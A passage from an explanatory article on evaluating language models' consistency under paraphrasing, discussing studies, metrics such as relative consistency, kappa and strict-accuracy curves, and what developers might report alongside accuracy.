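| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 69.7% → 73.5% | 15.8 → 13.8 points |
| Qwen-3 4B, general knowledge | 80.2% → 82.1% | 13.9 → 13.2 points |
| Llama-3.1 8B, mathematics | 73.8% → 68.5% | 26.4 → 20.1 points |
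| Mistral 7B, mathematics | 34.4% → 40.5% | 15.1 → 16.3 points |
| Qwen-3 4B, mathematics | 94.2% → 95.1% | 4.5 → 3.5 points |

On general knowledge, all three models improved on both measures. On mathematics, Llama became more consistent but less accurate, while Mistral became more accurate but slightly less consistent. Choi notes the possible trade-off in Llama's results. Mistral may have become less consistent because it had been getting most questions wrong whatever the wording, and once it got some right, more of its answers could vary.

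Llama's gains probably look larger than they are. The questions were chosen because this same model had answered them inconsistently, and almost any change to a model would make it somewhat more consistent on questions chosen that way. The models were also trained on the same kinds of questions as those in the test. Training another copy on the questions without paraphrases would have shown how much of the improvement did not depend on the paraphrases.

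### Self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues tried a remedy without training, in which they instructed a model to write several paraphrases of a question and then answer it with those paraphrases as context. They hoped this would help the model retrieve facts it could produce for some wordings but not others. The table gives results for four of the seven models on questions from SimpleQA. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of attempted answers that were correct.

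| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | Correct among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% | 19% → 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% | 44% → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% | 45% → 49% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.5% → 1.1% | 2.4% → 21.8% | 97.2% → 77.1% | 17% → 5% |

The researchers count this as an improvement for six of the seven models because the share of correct answers rose. That is misleading for GPT-3.5, which declined far fewer questions and gave about nine additional wrong answers for every additional correct one. A user who prefers "I don't know" to a false answer would be worse off. The ratio was even worse for Qwen-2.5 7B, at about 32 to one.

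GPT-4.1 provides the strongest evidence for self-paraphrasing, since it gained 2.4 points in correct answers and only 0.2 in wrong ones. For the weaker models, an instruction to guess more often might have had a similar effect. The experiment also used only one wording of each question, so it did not test whether self-paraphrasing makes answers more consistent.

### Moving accuracy and consistency separately

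Training can change accuracy and consistency separately, and sometimes in opposite directions. Joint training raised Electra-large's agreement on swapped MNLI pairs but barely changed its accuracy, while the KL loss made BERT more consistent but less accurate. More fine-tuning data had the opposite effect on RoBERTa on ParaNLU.

Training can make a model's predictions more stable without making them more accurate. To stabilize a prediction, training only has to widen the margin between the highest-scoring label and the next one, relative to the shifts that rewording causes. It can do this just as well when the highest-scoring label is wrong, because correcting the prediction would require a different label to score highest.

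Only when accuracy is very high does it force a model to be fairly consistent as well.

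## Whether consistency should be reported as a separate score

Several groups of researchers want developers to report both accuracy and consistency, because either can change without the other. To measure consistency, someone has to write and check paraphrases, then run the model on all of them. This extra work is worthwhile only if developers or users learn something from the score that they can't learn by comparing accuracy on the original and paraphrased test sets.

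### Different faults behind equal accuracy

Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023), in *The ICL Consistency Test*, argue that a consistency score helps to identify what is wrong with a model. Suppose a prompted model labels the same share of sentences correctly under two equivalent instructions, but gets different sentences right each time. Weber and colleagues argue that its main problem is its reaction to an irrelevant change in the prompt, which needs a different fix from the general improvement at the task that accuracy alone would suggest.

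To measure this reaction, Weber and colleagues took 600 items from each of two inference datasets, MNLI and ANLI, and presented every item in 96 setups that differed in their instructions and worked examples. They compared the predicted labels with Cohen's kappa. For the eight models they tested, all from 2023 or earlier, no kappa was above 0.75. Some setups gave the model more help than others, such as five worked examples instead of two, so part of the disagreement was reasonable. But while choosing their instructions, they also found the case they had imagined. Two groups of instructions both gave high accuracy on ANLI but led to very different predictions.

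Accuracy can't separate the two faults, but counting changed answers doesn't always separate them either. Imagine two classifiers that choose among three labels:

- The first knows the answer for 55% of the texts and guesses on the other 45%. A third of its guesses are right, so its accuracy is 70% under each instruction.
- The second knows the answer for 80% of the texts, but it misreads one instruction on 10% of the texts and the other instruction on a different 10%. Its accuracy is also 70% each time.

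Each classifier is right under both instructions on 60% of the texts, under only one on 20%, and under neither on 20%. These results are the same even though the first classifier needs more knowledge and the second needs to handle changes in wording better. Testing more wordings would help to tell them apart. On the texts where only one answer was right, the first classifier, which guesses, would be right under about a third of the further wordings, and the second presumably under most of them.

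Results that stay the same across wordings are easier to interpret. If a classifier fails on the same 30% of texts in every wording, the wording is not causing the failures.

### Consistency as a sign of understanding

Jang and colleagues want researchers to evaluate consistency alongside accuracy. They argue from the meaning of the word "understand" that a model that understands two inputs with the same meaning should treat them alike.

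A model that answers inconsistently has failed to understand at least one of the two inputs, but it may answer consistently without understanding either. Even when inconsistency is used as evidence of misunderstanding, some should be tolerated, because people aren't perfectly consistent. When the researchers swapped the two sentences in QNLI, five human annotators kept 98.3% of their answers and RoBERTa-large kept 81.8%, although the model was more accurate. On MRPC, the annotators kept only 91.9% and RoBERTa-large kept 93.9%. Few would conclude that the model understood the MRPC sentences better, and with only 30 items per annotator, the small difference may be due to chance.

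Consistency far below the human level, as on QNLI, is therefore good evidence that a model lacks understanding, though high consistency is weak evidence that it understands.

### Equal treatment of equal cases

Two people who describe the same case in different words should get the same decision. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example involving an agent, which is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as databases. In the example, an airline's agent approves a refund request on three of five attempts and denies it on the other two. If one customer gets a refund and another in the same circumstances does not, the airline risks damage to its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

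The example concerns repeated runs of the same request, but the argument applies at least as well to differences in wording. If the agent refuses a customer by chance, a second try might succeed, but if it refuses because of a phrase in the message, sending the same message again would probably get the same refusal.

Accuracy counts wrong decisions but doesn't show how they are distributed. It therefore may not capture all the harm of inconsistency, even though at least one of two conflicting decisions must be wrong. Suppose two people send each of 1,000 messages, one in the original wording and one in the paraphrase. The table compares the mail filter from the earlier example with a perfectly consistent filter of the same accuracy.

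| | Both people get the right result | Only one does | Neither does | Wrong results in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail filter | 840 pairs | 120 pairs | 40 pairs | 200 |
| Consistent filter | 900 pairs | 0 pairs | 100 pairs | 200 |

The consistent filter treats both people in every pair the same, but it fails both in 100 pairs instead of 40. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much one values equal treatment for its own sake. Equal treatment may matter little in a shop's mailbox, but it matters more for refunds, benefits or exam grades, where people can compare their results and may have a right to it.

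It also matters whether anyone reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an inconsistent suggestion from a coding assistant is merely annoying, because a person checks it before using it. When the model's answer is the final decision, nobody catches the inconsistency.

### Classifiers that always give the same label

A filter that labels every message "not spam" would get a perfect consistency score but be useless, and some trained classifiers have behaved this way. This rules out replacing accuracy with consistency, but not reporting both, because the filter's poor accuracy would then be visible.

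A partial bias towards one label is harder to spot. Weber and colleagues checked for it by calculating the entropy of each model's predictions across all items. The smaller models without instruction tuning leaned towards a single label, so their consistency scores may be too high. Publishing how often a model gives each label would let readers check for this bias.

### Relative consistency

Rabanser and colleagues also answer the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They agree that a model that is always right would be reliable, but note that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder tests. Their answer is slightly incomplete, because accuracy well below 100% already limits how inconsistent a model can be. A fair comparison between models should therefore consider how consistent each one is given its accuracy.

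Johnson and Marasović (2023), in *How Much Consistency Is Your Accuracy Worth?*, propose a score called *relative consistency*. They arrange a test set in pairs and count a pair as consistent only if the model gets both items right, which is strict accuracy with two wordings. They then ask how many consistent pairs a model with the same accuracy would have if its errors were randomly distributed.

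Suppose a model gets 8 of 10 items right in five pairs. There are 45 ways to place its two errors:

- In 5 of them, both errors fall in the same pair, which leaves 4 of 5 pairs fully right.
- In the other 40, the errors fall in different pairs, which leaves 3 of 5 pairs fully right.

The chance of 4 consistent pairs is therefore 5/45, or 1/9. Placing the errors one at a time gives the same result, because only one of the nine remaining items is paired with the item that has the first error.

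In general, let *n* be the number of pairs, *a* the number of items right and *c* the number of pairs fully right. If C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things from *n*, the probability of *c* consistent pairs is

C(*n*, *c*) × C(*n* − *c*, *a* − 2*c*) × 2^(*a* − 2*c*) / C(2*n*, *a*).

The first factor counts the ways to choose the pairs with both items right. The second counts the ways to choose the pairs with only one item right, and the power of two counts the ways to choose which item that is in each pair. The denominator counts all the ways to get *a* items right.

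Relative consistency is the probability that a random arrangement has *no more* consistent pairs than the model. In the example, a model with 4 consistent pairs scores 100%, and a model with 3 scores 40/45, or 89%. The abstract reverses this definition, describing the score as the probability that an equally accurate model "would surpass the consistency of the proposed model". By that definition the better model would score 0%, but in the formula in the body of the paper and in all its results, 100% is the best score. The score can also mislead on small tests. In the example, 89% sounds good but is the worst score a model with this accuracy can get.

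Relative consistency is more informative on larger tests. Johnson and Marasović compare two imaginary models on 100 pairs. The first gets 130 of the 200 items right and 45 pairs fully right, and the second gets 150 items and 55 pairs. If errors were random, the models would get about 42 and 56 pairs fully right, so the first is above its expected value and the second is slightly below. The first model's relative consistency is 93.0%, and the second's is 37.1%. Most users should still prefer the second model, because it gets more items and more pairs right. Relative consistency is more useful to a researcher who wants to know which training method encourages consistency.

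### Contrast sets and paraphrases

Johnson and Marasović designed their score for contrast sets, not paraphrases. A contrast set contains slightly different items whose correct answers may differ. In their example, one question asks which of two plant genera has more species, and the other asks which has fewer. A model that ignores this difference gives the same answer twice and gets one question wrong. With paraphrases, the model should ignore the difference in wording and give the same answer.

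Results for the large version of UnifiedQA-v2 on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain a negation, show how much this matters. Each pair contains a passage and an edited version, which either paraphrases the negation or changes what it applies to.

| Change to the passage | Accuracy | Pairs fully right | Relative consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation paraphrased | 66.3% | 58.2% | 100.0% |
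| Scope of the negation changed | 66.8% | 42.9% | 17.1% |

The model's accuracy is nearly the same in both rows, but a tendency to repeat the same answer helps the model in the first row and hurts it in the second.

The first row also shows why 100% relative consistency doesn't mean that a model ignores wording. The model was right on only one passage in about 16% of the pairs, which is twice the gap between its accuracy and its share of pairs fully right. It still scores 100% because random errors would almost never produce so few split pairs. Doing better than random errors is easy with paraphrases, because the formula assumes that all items are equally difficult. In practice, some questions are harder than others in any wording, so errors tend to fall in the same pairs even if the model is quite sensitive to wording.

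Kappa makes the same kind of correction and leaves a wider range for distinguishing highly consistent models. It is about 0.63 for the paraphrased pairs if the model was equally accurate on both versions. Kappa is therefore better for comparing paraphrase consistency between models of different accuracy.

### Whether accuracy and consistency rise together

If the more accurate of two models were always the more consistent one, developers would not need to measure consistency. The broadest test of this idea is *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), in which Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues ran 34 models on about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice tests, including MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag. They used GPT-4o mini to write five paraphrases of each question and kept the wording and order of the answer options the same. They took the most probable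 option as the model's answer. On average, models gave at least two different answers to 15% to 30% of the questions, depending on the test.

Accuracy and consistency had a correlation of +0.79 among models with more than 15 billion parameters. Among smaller models, the correlation was −0.51, so the less accurate ones tended to be more consistent.

The negative figure is probably due largely to models whose answers hardly depended on the questions. On each test, six of the smaller models had almost identical scores, such as 25% on HellaSwag and 27% on OpenBookQA. Models that always chose the same option would produce this pattern and be perfectly consistent.

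Differences between tests could produce part of the positive correlation of 0.79 between accuracy and consistency, even if the models themselves did not differ. Each model appears six times in the calculation, once per test, and some tests are harder than others. Models were less consistent on RACE, a reading test, where the larger models were also less accurate. Even taken at face value, the correlation leaves about 38% of the variance in consistency unexplained by accuracy.

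An older study, *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2023), concluded that consistency and truthfulness were independent. Eight models answered paraphrased questions from TruthfulQA in their own words, and larger models in the OPT family were generally more consistent but less truthful. TruthfulQA is an unusual case because it asks about misconceptions that larger models of that period had often learned. Still, the result shows that the connection between the two properties depends on the test as well as the model.

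Changing how a model answers can also raise accuracy while lowering consistency. When Lunardi and colleagues asked models to write out five lines of reasoning and take a majority vote, accuracy typically rose by less than 3% among models that could follow the instructions, while consistency fell by about 7% across models. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the drop in consistency.

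### What a separate score adds when rankings hold

One result from the same study supports leaving evaluation as it is. Paraphrasing lowered most models' scores but barely changed their order. On every test, the accuracy rankings before and after paraphrasing had a Kendall's tau above 0.9. This measure is 1 minus twice the share of pairs that swap places, so fewer than 5% of model pairs swapped. Someone who only wants to know which model is more accurate can probably rely on the original questions.

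Both rankings are by accuracy, so they don't show that the most accurate model is also the most consistent. The models' average accuracies also ranged from 24% to 87%, and rewording was unlikely to reverse most of the differences between them. A developer usually has to choose between two models with similar scores, and a consistency score could determine that choice.

A ranking also doesn't show how often the chosen model will change its answer. The estimate of 15% to 30% does, though it may be too high, because Lunardi and colleagues left manual checks of the paraphrases to later work. As indirect evidence of the paraphrases' quality, they point out that models gave more distinct answers as paraphrases were added. But adding paraphrases can never lower the number of distinct answers, and faulty paraphrases would also raise it.

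### Strict accuracy as a single score

Strict accuracy credits a model for an item only if it answers every wording correctly, so it may seem to make a second score unnecessary. It can show differences that ordinary accuracy does not. In *CAT*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) gave eight models medical exam questions from MedQA, with the answer options in ten different orders. These are equivalent inputs but not paraphrases. The table compares a general model with a version its developers trained further on medical text.

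| Model | Accuracy, original order | Average accuracy over all orders | Strict accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 56.6% | 56.8% | 39.0% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B | 70.3% | 65.9% | 33.2% |

The medical model is 13.7 points more accurate on the original questions, but the general model answers more questions correctly regardless of how the options are ordered. The medical model's extra training seems to have added knowledge that it can use only when the options are in certain positions. A hospital would choose a different model if it compared strict accuracy instead of ordinary accuracy.

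That choice shouldn't be based on strict accuracy alone. Johnson and Marasović describe two models that both get two of five pairs fully right, but one is right on 4 of the 10 items and the other on 7. Strict accuracy is 40% for both, yet a user who asks one question in one wording has a 40% chance of a right answer from the first model and a 70% chance from the second. The medical model has the same kind of advantage, since it is right more often on average over all the orders. Strict accuracy also doesn't separate ignorance from sensitivity to wording, which was Weber and colleagues' reason for measuring consistency.

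### A curve for accuracy and consistency

Cavalin and colleagues therefore plot a curve instead of choosing one level of strictness. For each question, they calculate the share of versions that the model answers correctly. The curve shows how many questions reach a required share as that share rises from 0% to 100%. Its value at 100% is strict accuracy.

For example, the grid used earlier to compare consistency scores had five complaints with five wordings each. The classifier was right on 5, 4, 4, 2 and 0 of the wordings for the five complaints.

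| Wordings that must be right | Complaints that meet the requirement |
|---|---|
| at least 1 of 5 | 80% |
| at least 2 of 5 | 80% |
| at least 3 of 5 | 60% |
| at least 4 of 5 | 60% |
| all 5 | 20% |

The average of the right-hand column is 60%, the same as the classifier's accuracy. The two are always equal because a complaint with four right answers meets four of the five requirements, and so counts as four fifths of a complaint in the average. The area under the curve therefore measures average accuracy, and consistency affects only the curve's shape. For example, a classifier that was always right on three of five complaints and always wrong on the other two would have a flat line at 60%.

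Cavalin and colleagues also summarize the curve in an index called CORE, which multiplies the area under the curve by a measure of how closely the curve resembles that of a perfect model. On MedQA, CORE is 0.424 for the medical model and 0.318 for the general one, so the index does not show the reversal visible in the curve. They say that developers should still evaluate accuracy and consistency independently.

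Consistency here means the share of answers that are correct, so a question that always gets the same wrong answer has a consistency of zero. The curve can't show whether a model that gets a question wrong keeps choosing the same wrong option or chooses several different ones.

### Reliability as several scores

Rabanser and colleagues go further and divide reliability into four parts, which they measure with twelve scores:

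- *consistency*, whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike
- *robustness*, whether performance holds up when tools fail, data formats change or someone rewords the instructions
- *predictability*, whether the agent's confidence matches its results
- *safety*, how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does

One study tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on general assistant tasks and simulated customer service. Accuracy improved much more than reliability over that period. Most models lost little accuracy when tools failed or formats changed, but the loss from reworded instructions varied widely between models.

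Their score for rewording is accuracy on the paraphrased instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. Like any comparison of two accuracies, it doesn't detect changed predictions that leave overall accuracy the same. The mail filter would score 1 (90% divided by 90%) despite its 120 changed predictions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review that adopts the four parts, also treats paraphrases in terms of how performance changes.

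Applying the score for repeated runs to paraphrases would solve the problem. For each task, let *p* be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The score is the average of (2*p* − 1)² across tasks, which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on each task, and 0 if it succeeds half the time on every task. Since (2*p* − 1)² equals 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*), the score is 2 × P_C − 1, with P_C calculated from repeated runs instead of paraphrases. Using one formula for both would let researchers measure how much inconsistency rewording adds to the agent's ordinary variation between runs.

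This score depends on accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their scores as independent of it. Like P_C, the score has a floor, which is (2A − 1)² for an overall accuracy of A. With enough runs, a model with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, while a model with 50% accuracy can score 0. Readers therefore need to see accuracy to interpret the other scores, even when each is reported separately.

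### What to report

Developers don't have to choose a single consistency score. For two wordings and two labels, they can publish four counts from which readers can calculate accuracy, flip rate, strict accuracy or kappa, whichever they need. A report on the mail filter might contain the following, with invented figures for the last two rows.

| Entry | Mail filter |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original and paraphrased messages | 90% and 90% of 1,000 messages |
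| Broken and repaired items | 60 and 60 |
| Items right in both versions and wrong in both | 840 and 40 |
| How the developer checked the paraphrases | Two people reread the 120 pairs that flipped and found that 8 paraphrases had changed the meaning |
| Same-wording baseline | 4 of 1,000 predictions changed when the filter labeled the original messages again |

Readers need the last two rows to avoid attributing every flip to wording. Here, 8 flips came from faulty paraphrases and about 4 would probably have happened without any rewording, which leaves roughly 108, or 11% of the messages.

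If the task has three or more labels, the report also needs to give the number of items that moved from one wrong label to another. If the test uses more than two wordings, the report should state how many and ideally include the prediction for each one. The baseline for a prompted model should use the same settings as the main test and the same number of runs for each wording.
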